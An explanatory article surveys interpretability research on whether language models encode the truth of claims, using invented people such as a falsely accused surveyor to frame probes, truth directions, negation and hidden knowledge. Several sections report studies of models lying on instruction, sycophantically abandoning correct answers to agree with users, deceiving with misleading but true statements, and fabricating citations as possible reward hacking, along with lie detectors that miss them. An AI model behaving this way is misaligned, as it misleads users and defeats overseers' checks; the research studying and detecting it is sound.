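# Do language models internally represent whether a claim about a real person is true?

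## What the question asks and how researchers look inside a model

Large language models learn from large collections of human writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They sometimes write falsehoods about real people, including accusations of crimes those people never committed, and some of the accused have gone to court. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have asked whether a model's internal state differs between true and false statements. If it does, the internal state of a model writing a false accusation might indicate that the accusation is false.

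Edwin Tarrowby, an invented private citizen, is a retired land surveyor who has never faced a criminal charge. A user asks a chatbot who he is, and the model falsely answers that he is a former accountant convicted of fraud in 2014. The question is whether the model internally represented that claim as false when it wrote it.

That question combines three others. The first is whether the model recognises Tarrowby, meaning that it learned any facts about someone of that name in training. The second is whether it recalls a fact that bears on the claim, such as his real profession or a court record. The third is whether it represents the claim itself as false, or at least as unsupported, which is not the same thing. The answers can differ. A model may have learned a great deal about a famous quarterback but nothing about whether he ever stood trial. It may have learned nothing about Tarrowby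 and still write the claim about him. In his case, an internal signal for "unfamiliar name" would also be easy to mistake for a signal for "baseless accusation", because the name and the accusation appear together.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes concepts, such as "cat", from propositions, such as "the cat sat on the mat". The usual methods for reading a network's internal states find concepts. Propositions can also be found. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and could then read from its activity whether a black tile stood on a particular square. To show that a model represents an accusation as false, researchers have to find a signal about the whole claim, not just the name in it. The relevant experiments use ordinary facts, such as which country a city lies in, rather than accusations, so applying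 their results to Tarrowby is an inference.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Names are often split into several tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes four tokens: Piet, ro, Men, nea. "Tarrowby" would very likely be split too.

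The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists up through a stack of layers. Every layer adds two things to each list. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text. A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's list separately, and many researchers regard it as a store of learned facts. Writing h for one token's list and ℓ for the layer:

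h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

So the list is a running total. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Its value for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token sentence about Tarrowby produces 320 hidden states containing about 1.3 million unlabeled numbers.

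Attention in these models lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the entire sentence. This is why researchers often examine it. The model also uses that state to produce the next word, and does so in the same way whether the word is "fraud" or "surveyor". After the top layer, it converts the state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

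### Training and testing a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to studies from 2015 that looked for grammatical and semantic properties in representations of words, and researchers later used it to look for truth.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, offer a clean example. They took 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, and ran each one through Llama-3.1-8B. At a given layer they saved the hidden state of the final token. They then trained a probe on 1,116 of the statements and kept 478 back for testing. The probe computes

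score = σ(w · (h − μ))

where h is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state over the training statements, w is a list of 4,096 weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w until true statements score high and false ones low. The language model itself never changes. One can picture each hidden state as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions and w as an arrow through that space. If true and false statements separate along the arrow, researchers call it a truth direction. Poulis and colleagues repeated the exercise at every layer.

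The researchers measure a probe's success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect probe yields 1. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks statements. It does not determine the score at which a developer should block a sentence, or what fraction of the blocked sentences would be true, which also depends on how common false sentences are.

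On the city statements, the probe's AUROC was close to 1 from layer 8 onward. But a good score on held-out statements of the same form is a weak test of whether a probe detects truth. When Poulis and colleagues applied the same early-layer probes to negated statements ("The city of Boston is not in Australia"), AUROC fell to about 0, meaning the probes ranked the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. At those layers, the probes had picked up something about the wording, and the problem went away only in the middle of the network.

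Probes can also succeed by memorisation. Belinkov describes a check by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who assigned random labels to the same inputs and trained a second probe to predict them. If the second probe does nearly as well as the original, the high score reflects the probe's capacity and not the model's contents. Simple linear probes, like the one above, tend to do better on this check than complicated ones. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a low score that the model lacks the information, since the probe may be too simple to find it.

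### How a model recalls a fact about a person

A probe detects a property without explaining how the model came to represent it. For facts about named people, the historical starting point is a 2023 study of factual recall by Geva and colleagues. Factual recall is the process by which a model retrieves a learned attribute of a named subject. The researchers gave GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) unfinished sentences such as "Elvis Presley played the". For each model, they kept about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly, then disabled parts of the computation to see which ones recall depended on.

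In the early layers, the model adds information associated with the person to the hidden state at the last token of the name. Geva and colleagues converted that state into its 50 most probable tokens and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, the share was close to half. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Switching off early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

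Attention in the middle layers then carries this information to the last token of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. When the researchers blocked the path from the name to the last token, the probability of the right answer dropped by as much as 60 percent. Blocking the path from the remaining words, which specify the requested fact, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. This second effect occurred at earlier layers, so the request reaches the last token before the information about the person does.

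Late layers extract the answer from the many attributes now associated with the name, only one of which fits. In 68 percent of the sentences given to GPT-2, at least one attention layer put forward the same word that the model then output. This is more than copying, because that word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's own hidden state.

The division into enriching, carrying and extracting follows a restatement of Geva and colleagues' account in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Geva and colleagues count the arrival of the request as a separate step, and they treat carrying and extracting as a single operation performed by attention. Later work narrowed the claim about where facts are stored. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on 17 models. Early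 MLPs played the expected role in the GPT and Llama families, but the earliest attention layers contributed more in models built on Alibaba's Qwen.

A larger gap in Tarrowby's case is that Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. When the model doesn't know a name, its early layers can add almost no information about the person. Cheang and colleagues imagine a prompt about the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a person the model has learned nothing about. The model answers "Portland" anyway. The fraud conviction may be the same kind of invention, but one that harms someone. The three steps also describe only how the model gets from a name to an attribute in its output, and they don't include checking that attribute against anything else the model has learned. If models do represent claims as true or false, they must do so through a process that these steps don't describe.

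### Claims a model reads and claims it writes

In the city experiment, the model read statements written by the researchers, whereas in Tarrowby's case the model itself is the author. Poulis and colleagues distinguish between these cases. They study whether a statement in the input is true, and treat the correctness of a model's own output as a parallel line of research.

If a statement is in the input, a probe can read the hidden state at the final token, after the whole claim has appeared. But when a model is writing an answer, the hidden state that yields the word "fraud" exists before the claim does, so the choice of token to examine matters a good deal. Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that signals of truth concentrate in the exact tokens of the answer, according to the summary in *Not One Belief* (2026). The two cases also involve different kinds of falsehoods. A false statement in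 a dataset may pair a city with a country that no model would be likely to write next to it. The mistakes in a model's own text are mostly continuations to which the model gave a high probability, which presumably makes them harder to tell from the truth.

A probe that separates true statements from false ones can fail completely on citations written by a model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a preregistered study from 2026, trained probes on 4,026 true and false statements from two question sets, then applied them to real and fabricated citations written by an eight-billion-parameter model. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out statements, but no layer did better than 0.528 on the citations. The hidden states came from a compressed copy of the model, which may have blurred them somewhat, but probes using the same copy worked well on the statements.

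Training a probe on the model's own answers avoids the crossing, but wrong answers often differ from right ones in their visible text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a baseline using ten features of that text matched or beat probes on hidden states. Question difficulty can also mislead, because a probe that only detects hard questions will predict errors fairly well. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controlled for question difficulty and found that, early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little when comparing answers to different questions. They still helped separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The second comparison is much closer to the Tarrowby case, where the choice is between two sentences about the same man.

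### Why a readable signal may go unused

Even if a probe detected "false" in the hidden states behind the fraud sentence, that signal might have played no part in writing it. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model is finished, and Belinkov's central criticism is that early work assumed a link between the probe and the model. Hidden states can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

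Testing for use means interfering. One method, amnesic probing, removes the part of a hidden state that lies along the probe's direction w,

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

and lets the model carry on from h′. Another, steering, pushes the hidden state along a chosen direction and watches whether behaviour follows. Results have gone both ways since the early studies of grammar that Belinkov reviews. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted hidden states with the help of a probe and improved a model's agreement between subject and verb, whereas Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that a property can be easy to read and still make little difference when it is gone.

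Truth probes can also rely on features that have little effect on a model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then analyzed a truth probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into simpler components called features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. Even the removals that flipped the most answers did not make the model more truthful. In one run of 800 statements, they changed "True" to "False" 86 times and "False" to "True" 4 times, regardless of which answer was correct.

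*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a starker case in the model Minerva-7B. On 25 prompts where a false answer had displaced the true one, deleting the probe's direction never restored the true answer, while deleting the false word's direction restored it 11 times. A null result like the probe's calls for caution because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model may store the same information in several places and use another copy when one is deleted.

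A company that wants to catch the fraud sentence before a user sees it needs only a signal it can read, but arguing that the model wrote the sentence despite representing it as false also requires evidence that the signal was available to the process that chose the words.

### Four answers

Researchers have drawn four conclusions from experiments like these. The first is that models encode truth, with hidden states separating true claims from false ones along one direction or, according to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), along several directions of varying generality. The second, from Orgad and colleagues' *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), is that a model can hold the right answer internally while it writes a wrong one. The third is that models only recognise the person, so the internal activity at "Edwin Tarrowby" marks an unfamiliar name and would occur whether the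 sentence went on to mention fraud or surveying. The fourth, from Cheang and colleagues, is that hidden states mainly register whether the model is recalling something it learned. In that case, a false accusation based on a strong association with a famous name would produce hidden states much like those for a fact.

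## The view that models encode truth as a direction

A language model would predict text better if it represented whether the text so far is true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give the example of a model that has just written "The sun orbits the Earth". The next sentence is more likely to be about this being an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to be about other planets. A model that represented the difference could still write the false sentence, because it picks each word before the claim is complete. After "convicted of", for example, the model in Tarrowby's case would need some crime to finish the phrase.

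### Probes with and without labels

To test the idea, Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took a true sentence from a table of facts and made a false one by swapping in a value from another row, so that the atomic number of hydrogen became 34. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which is more flexible than a linear probe. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning which facts about the test topic are true. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71 percent for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83 percent for Llama-2-7B. When they instead asked OPT-6.7b whether the sentences were true, using a prompt with a few solved examples, accuracy was about 54 percent.

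The classifier's scores reflected more than how probable a sentence was. OPT-6.7b gave a higher probability to "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" than to "Jennifer Aniston is a female person", presumably because hardly anyone writes the second sentence. The classifier correctly scored the first sentence lower, at 0.08 compared with 0.64. But it also gave only 0.05 to a sentence calling Kevin Durant a "basketeer", a rare word for a basketball player, so odd wording could still make a true sentence score as false. On 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, accuracy fell to 64 percent at best, or 71 percent with a stricter threshold.

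Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels, since people cannot always supply them. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a yes-or-no question and appends each answer in turn, which produces two texts of which exactly one is true. A linear probe assigns the "Yes" text a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" text a probability p⁻. Training minimises the average over all questions of

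loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by assigning 0.5 to every text, so the second term penalises the probe unless it assigns a low probability to one of the two answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, and two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. A probe that only detected that both texts were about fraud, and assigned 0.9 to each, would have a loss of 1.45. The researchers first subtract the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from the hidden state of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, to keep the probe from just detecting the words "Yes" and "No".

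Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method reached 71.2 percent accuracy, against 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Another test began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the method stayed above 80 percent using the same model's hidden states. The hidden states therefore still carried information about the right answer when the model's output had become less accurate.

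It is less clear that the probe found truth. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", and Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. A probe could also satisfy the loss by tracking any other property that one answer has and its opposite lacks, such as agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the method has a hidden assumption that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, which may not be true.

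### The difference of means and the problem of fame

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to labels but used about the simplest probe possible. They average the hidden states of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻), and take the arrow from one average to the other as the truth direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new statement with hidden state x then gets the score

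score = θ · (x − m)

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false".

The formula shows how such a probe goes wrong. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, one for truth and one for how famous the person is, and a false claim about a very famous person had the hidden state (0.5, 4). The table lists this claim's scores from probes trained on two different datasets. In the first, the true and false claims are about equally famous people. In the second, most of the true claims are about famous people and most of the false ones are about obscure people.

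| | Fame balanced | True claims mostly about the famous |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of true claims | (2, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Mean of false claims | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Difference θ | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Midpoint m | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Claim's offset from m | (−0.5, 2) | (−0.5, 2) |
| Score | 2 × (−0.5) + 0 × 2 = −1 | 2 × (−0.5) + 2 × 2 = +3 |
| Verdict | false | true |

The model and the claim are the same in both columns, but in the second the direction also reflects fame, which outweighs truth. The same probe makes the opposite error on obscure people. A false claim about Tarrowby at (0.5, 0) would score −5, which looks like a success, but a true claim about him at (1.5, 0) would score −3, so the probe would flag both the fraud conviction and the surveying career as false.

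Most of the published datasets avoid this problem by pairing true and false sentences about the same subject. Marks and Tegmark wrote one of each for every city, so well-known cities appear equally often in true and false sentences. They also drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true sentences, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. A collection of real accusations would be much harder to balance, because convictions that a researcher can verify tend to involve people in the news, while invented ones can be about anybody.

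Even in paired statements, a true sentence usually joins two things that often occur together, like Beijing and China, and a false one usually doesn't. Marks and Tegmark call this "close association" and used negation to separate it from truth. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but Paris and France are strongly associated. The probability Llama-2-70B assigned to a sentence correlated with its truth at −0.63 among their negated city statements and at −0.89 among their negated Spanish translations. A probe that had learned only which text is likely should therefore fail badly on these statements. Probes that the researchers trained on likely and unlikely text did fail, scoring worse than chance on some of these sets.

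The truth probes transferred better. Probes trained only on number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") and their opposites correctly classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translation statements in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. This is the most persuasive transfer result of the early work because number comparisons and translations share neither a topic nor a sentence pattern. Transfer was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter version, and the researchers suggest that larger models develop more abstract features.

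They then tested whether the model uses the direction. The prompt contained two translation statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. When the third statement was false, they added the direction, θ, to the hidden states at the end of that statement. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. With a direction taken from statements about cities and their negations, Llama-2-13B scored 0.85. When they instead subtracted the direction for true statements, the score was 0.97. A logistic regression probe classified statements about as accurately, but its direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52.

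These interventions are strong evidence that the model uses some such signal when prompted to judge whether a statement is true, but a user who asks who Edwin Tarrowby is hasn't requested that judgment. Plausibility could also account for part of the effect. In a control, a direction taken from likely and unlikely text with no factual content scored 0.70 when added to false statements, and truth and probability are highly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish test set.

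### Negation

The best-known objection to this research concerns negation. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and Burns and colleagues' method and found that both fail to generalise in very basic ways. The tests used LLaMA-30B, according to the summary in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. The classifier, trained on affirmative sentences, failed when the same sentences were negated. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

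This matters a lot for accusations, because a denial contains nearly the same words as the charge. "Edwin Tarrowby did not commit fraud" is true, but a detector that reacts to his name appearing with a crime would mark it false, and might delete the correction when it is meant to delete libel.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a second direction. They model the hidden state of a statement as

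h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only in affirmative sentences and points the opposite way in negated ones.

The failure follows by algebra. The gap between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative sentences and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative sentences points along t_G + t_P, so its ability to separate negated sentences depends on

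(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If the two directions are equally strong, the probe cannot distinguish true negated sentences from false ones. If t_P is stronger, the probe classifies true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences lets researchers isolate t_G.

Bürger and colleagues found this structure in Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-13B and Google's Gemma-7B. In Llama-3-8B, their probe classified about 94 percent of statements on unseen topics correctly, but logistic regression trained on the same data did equally well. The probe did better than logistic regression on text less like the training data. Its accuracy was 75 percent, compared with 70, on statements joined by "and" or "or", and 95 percent, compared with 79, on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3-8B wrote its own replies.

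The last result comes closest to a false accusation because the model wrote the falsehoods itself. In one scenario, the prompt mentions that a house has termites, and the model, playing an estate agent keen to sell it, tells the buyer that it knows of no bugs. The hidden states only had to reflect a conflict between the reply and a fact a few lines above it, whereas no such fact precedes the sentence about Tarrowby. The test was also small, with 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies.

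Poulis and colleagues later repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and t_G only 9 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had examined, each explained about a third. In the middle layers, t_G became dominant as t_P weakened. By the formula above, the greater strength of t_P in early layers explains why their probes there gave reversed scores to negated statements. They present the finding as a limit on universality, because the two-dimensional structure appears only in some layers. It also supports the view that models encode truth, because the negation objection then applies mostly to probes placed at too early a layer.

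### How training could produce a truth direction

Nobody labels a model's training text as true or false, so such a direction needs an explanation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and falsehoods near other falsehoods. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

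They tested whether this would be enough by training a model on artificial texts. Each text contained a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, with the attributes either both correct or both random. In the main experiment, the model was a one-layer transformer and 99 percent of the texts had correct attributes. The model memorised the right attribute for each subject within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could not separate true texts from false ones until about batch 7,500. Around then, the model also began to assign a lower probability to a correct second attribute when the first was wrong.

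Researchers traced how the truth signal arises in a simplified model. The model retrieves the attribute it memorised for the subject and combines it with the attribute in the text, giving the two opposite signs. If the attributes match, they largely cancel, leaving a shorter hidden state than if they differ. The model then rescales hidden states to a standard length, as most language models do, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. This rescaling also makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true statement.

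Larger models show some of the same behaviour. Small transformers with several layers went through the same two stages when trained on real facts about one relation at a time, such as where people work. In Llama-3-8B, when two false sentences came before a statement about the language someone speaks, the probability of the right answer was less than a quarter of its value after two true sentences. Shifting the hidden states from the average for false text towards the average for true text tended to raise that probability again.

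Ravfogel and colleagues present their account as one possible mechanism, and the evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker than the rest. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" 0.09 percent of the time, about double the 0.04 percent expected if the labels were independent. But this label means that the article presents the event as not having happened. An accurate report that a minister did not resign would give the resignation this label, so the figure may measure how denials cluster and provide little evidence about errors.

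If the mechanism is right, it limits what a truth direction could do for Tarrowby, because the comparison needs a memorised attribute and the model has none for him. "Truth" here also means only the attribute that training text most often attaches to a subject. If thousands of pages repeat a false allegation about a well-known person, the model could memorise the allegation as the attribute, and a correct denial would then produce the mismatch.

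### One direction or many

Poulis and colleagues also tested when a truth direction stops working, using facts that the model demonstrably had. They gave it statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list. Probes were almost perfect with two cities on the list, but performance fell sharply with three. With five, the AUROC was about 0.75 even for probes trained on exactly that task. Performance on arithmetic declined similarly as the number of operations grew. The direction seems to reflect facts that a model can retrieve much more than inferences from those facts. Recognizing that an allegation is false because the accused was in another country at the time would require such an inference.

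The truth direction also moved when Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, and many probes trained without the question lost accuracy. But probes trained on arithmetic with the question included worked almost perfectly on simple statements about cities, which they had not done without it. Asking for an assessment apparently makes the model represent different kinds of truth more similarly, but ordinary questions about a person don't include such a request.

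The most ambitious attempt to reconcile these results is *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues. They argue that directions of different generality exist side by side, some shared across all kinds of truth and some specific to one. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical (the boiling point of water)
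- logical (what follows from two premises)
- fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor)
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. To collect examples, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, asked them again as a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. The truth probes had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these cases, close to guessing. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest and the researchers counted true statements as the lies. The later discussion of lies and mistakes considers whether switching answers to agree with a user counts as dishonest.

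A probe trained on all the types together, including both kinds of lying, performed well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction was there all along and that training on narrower data had not revealed it. One set of weights did separate all these cases, which shows that they share a direction. But the probe was trained on examples of each type, so its success leaves open whether the same direction would work for a new type, such as accusations. The researchers warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new forms of deception.

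Steering results are harder to reconcile with a single truth signal. The researchers pushed the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B along different directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one. Domain-specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are small, changing the odds by 5 to 7 percent, and they almost disappeared on questions where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a blend of domain-specific ones, readable by a probe but not used by the model as a unit.

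Larger models help, but a direction that works across many datasets can still fail on a new one. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When prompts gave the models reasons to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the probes did much worse on 13 models that had acquired hidden beliefs through training. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that detectors trained on models' lies barely beat prompting a model to judge, once they were tested outside the training cases.

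### What the datasets contain about people

Several of these studies include statements about named people, all of them harmless. Azaria and Mitchell's 876 sentences on inventions include "Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language", and their classifier reached 89 percent accuracy on that topic in Llama-2-7B after training only on the other five topics. They list celebrities as a topic still to add. Bürger and colleagues used 406 sentences about the home countries of inventors, such as Galileo. Marks and Tegmark, as well as Ravfogel and colleagues, drew on CounterFact, a large set of factual statements. It covers people's birthplaces, employers and languages, including the fact that the Swedish scholar Olaus Rudbeck spoke Swedish. Poulis and colleagues' data include no statements about people.

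There is fair evidence that a model's hidden states distinguish true from false biographical facts about people it has learned about. None of the studies compares true and false accusations, and accusations differ from claims about birthplaces in ways that could cause a probe to misclassify them.

In the ethical statements used by Ying and colleagues, "true" means that the narrator behaved acceptably and "false" means that the narrator did not. Probes trained on ordinary facts separated the two groups well. This may reveal something about how language models represent truth, but it also suggests that a truth probe gives lower scores to sentences describing wrongdoing. Since every accusation describes wrongdoing, a probe could flag the claim about Tarrowby as false for that reason alone, and could do the same to an accurate report of someone else's conviction. Only a test with true and false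 accusations of equal seriousness could rule this out.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements, a point they credit to Levinstein and Herrmann. The distinction makes no difference for the location of Paris, but it matters for a rumour, because a false allegation that many people repeat is commonly believed but untrue.

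A probe with two outcomes also has to label every claim true or false, even when the model has no evidence either way. Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad have proposed probes with a third category, which could help test whether models distinguish false claims from unsupported ones.

Finally, some accusations contain no false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, no one ever charged Edwin Tarrowby with fraud, so the sentence "No court has ever cleared Edwin Tarrowby of fraud" is true, but most readers would take it as an accusation. Even a perfect truth probe would score that sentence as true.

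## The view that models know more than they say

Most of the truth probes so far classified statements that researchers had written. A stronger view is that when a model answers a question itself, it can represent the right answer in its hidden states and still write a wrong one. Suppose a court acquitted an invented mayor, Ada Quillfeather, of bribery after a widely reported trial. If a model writes that the court convicted her, its hidden states may, on this view, still have favoured "acquitted".

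### The tokens that carry the answer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Orgad and colleagues, first considers which part of an answer a probe should be applied to. Chatbots rarely reply in one word. Asked what Edwin Tarrowby did for a living, a model might write "Edwin Tarrowby worked for many years as an accountant before he retired", and only "accountant" makes the reply wrong. Orgad and colleagues' probes detected errors better at exact answer tokens, such as "accountant" here, than elsewhere, so a probe applied to the final full stop can miss a signal that was clearer a few words earlier.

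They then used a probe to choose between answers. A model picks each token partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. The researchers collected 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe scored highest. In one example, 29 of the 30 answers were wrong and the probe selected the right one. On the project page of *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, they take this as a hint that the model knows the right answer and that something else causes it to write the wrong one.

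A probe trained to detect errors on one task worked on another only if the two needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. Even then, it added little to what the output probabilities already showed. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several kinds of truthfulness rather than a universal one. This seems to conflict with Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes transferred from number comparisons to Spanish translations, although their statements were simpler and came from researchers, not from the model. A probe trained on trivia about people might still work on questions about criminal convictions, since both depend on recall.

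### Knowledge as a ranking

Picking out a right answer from 30 doesn't settle whether the model knows it. The probe might only detect that the model was unsure of the others, and a model can register that an answer is doubtful without having learned the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition that asks for more. For a question q, they take every pair made up of a correct answer a and a plausible incorrect answer b. Given some way S of scoring answers, the model's knowledge is

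K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)

If the correct answer scores higher in every pair, K is 1 and the model has full knowledge of the fact according to S. The score is external if it uses only the probabilities in the model's output, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge when some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

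Suppose someone asks a model who the invented novelist Maud Ellerwick married. The correct answer is Tomas Brand, and the candidate answers include two ways of writing his name and the names of three other men.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Hale | no | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Tomas Brand | yes | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Owen Marsh | no | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| T. Brand | yes | 0.02 | 0.50 |
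| Luis Ferrer | no | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. By output probability, "Tomas Brand" ranks above Marsh and Ferrer but below Hale, and "T. Brand" ranks above only Ferrer, so three of the six pairs are in the right order and K is 0.5. The probe orders five pairs correctly, and its only mistake is ranking Hale above "T. Brand", so its K is about 0.83, which is 67 percent higher. This model would write "Peter Hale" twice as often as "Tomas Brand", even though the probe ranks "Tomas Brand" first.

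K resembles AUROC but makes every comparison within one question, so a probe can't raise its score by detecting how famous the novelist is or how hard the question is.

### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues measured K on about 1,700 questions per model, covering four relations: whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represents a musician. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. A model guessing a capital city has about 200 options, whereas a spouse could be almost anyone. The marriage questions, around 400 per model, come closest to claims about a named person's life.

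For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, which another language model marked as right or wrong. If the answer in their database was not among the samples, they added it. Their internal score came from a linear probe that they trained on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. For each training question, they used one right answer and one wrong answer that the model had produced. This trained the probe to distinguish between plausible answers instead of detecting whether the model knew the subject. The researchers also kept the people and products in the training questions out of the test, so the probe could not memorise facts about them.

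The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four relations. Gekhman and colleagues found an average relative gap of 40 percent, for example 0.70 against 0.50. Because K is the share of pairs ordered correctly, this does not mean that models know 40 percent more facts than they state. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma-2-9B, 48 percent for Mistral-7B and 14 percent for Llama-3-8B. A smaller test of Qwen3-32B, with 200 answers per question, gave 12.5 percent. Four models are too few to show whether these differences come from size or training.

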